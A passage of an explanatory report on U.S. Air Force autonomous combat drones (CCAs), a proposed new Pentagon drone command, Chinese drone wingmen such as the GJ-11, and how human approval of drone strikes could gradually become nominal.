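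It is unclear how much the new command will affect CCAs. The Air Force runs the programme and will fly the aircraft with its fighter squadrons, and neither of Vincent's accounts mentions CCAs. The command may concentrate on the small drones that the services now buy separately. Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced the same day, might also influence CCAs. Its directors include Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which builds the FQ-44.

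The new command also gives Congress some leverage, because creating it takes legislation and lawmakers could attach a rule on human control to the bill. Pentagon officials were due to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December 2026 and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Congress's leverage is weaker, though, because the memo lets the secretary delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act, so the Pentagon could proceed without the bill.

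### China's drone wingmen

Chinese drones could affect both sides' decisions. China showed several new jet-powered combat drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. That November, its air force released video of a GJ-11, a stealthy tailless drone, flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. China also has a two-seat J-20, whose second crew member could direct drones. It has not made clear how many such drones are ready for combat, or what they do when they lose contact.

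China may have less need than the United States for drones that fire on their own, which would weaken the argument that the United States must match whatever China allows. Over the strait, Chinese drones would be within range of ground stations on the Chinese coast, while American pilots would be operating far forward. The U.S. Air Force also has few aircraft to jam China's links. It plans to buy only ten EA-37Bs, its new jamming aircraft, and both American teams in the 2035 game found that they had too few.

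The Air Force might also be more willing to let a cut-off CCA fire if it could attack only Chinese drones, because a correct shot would kill nobody and would be less likely to provoke China. But the CCA could again misidentify its target. The GJ-11, a Chinese drone, has much the same shape as the B-2 and B-21, crewed American stealth bombers that might be flying in the same airspace.

### Whether anybody would have to decide

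While the January 2023 directive remains in force, a CCA could find and attack targets on its own in wartime only if senior officials in Washington had approved it. A few officials would probably make that decision secretly and in a hurry, during a battle that was going badly. The claim that humans would lose control without anyone deciding it is therefore too strong. If the rewritten directive drops the review, however, the senior officials' approval would no longer be required.

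Officials in Washington would not have to sign off on smaller changes. Planners might extend the time limit on a pilot's approval from two minutes to twenty. A pilot who had approved attacks on fighters one at a time might start approving attacks on groups of four, then rely on the software to identify the aircraft in each group because her link was too slow to carry the evidence. As long as she selected a specific group, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous. The Air Force could truthfully report that a human had authorized every shot, even though she had checked hardly any of the targets.
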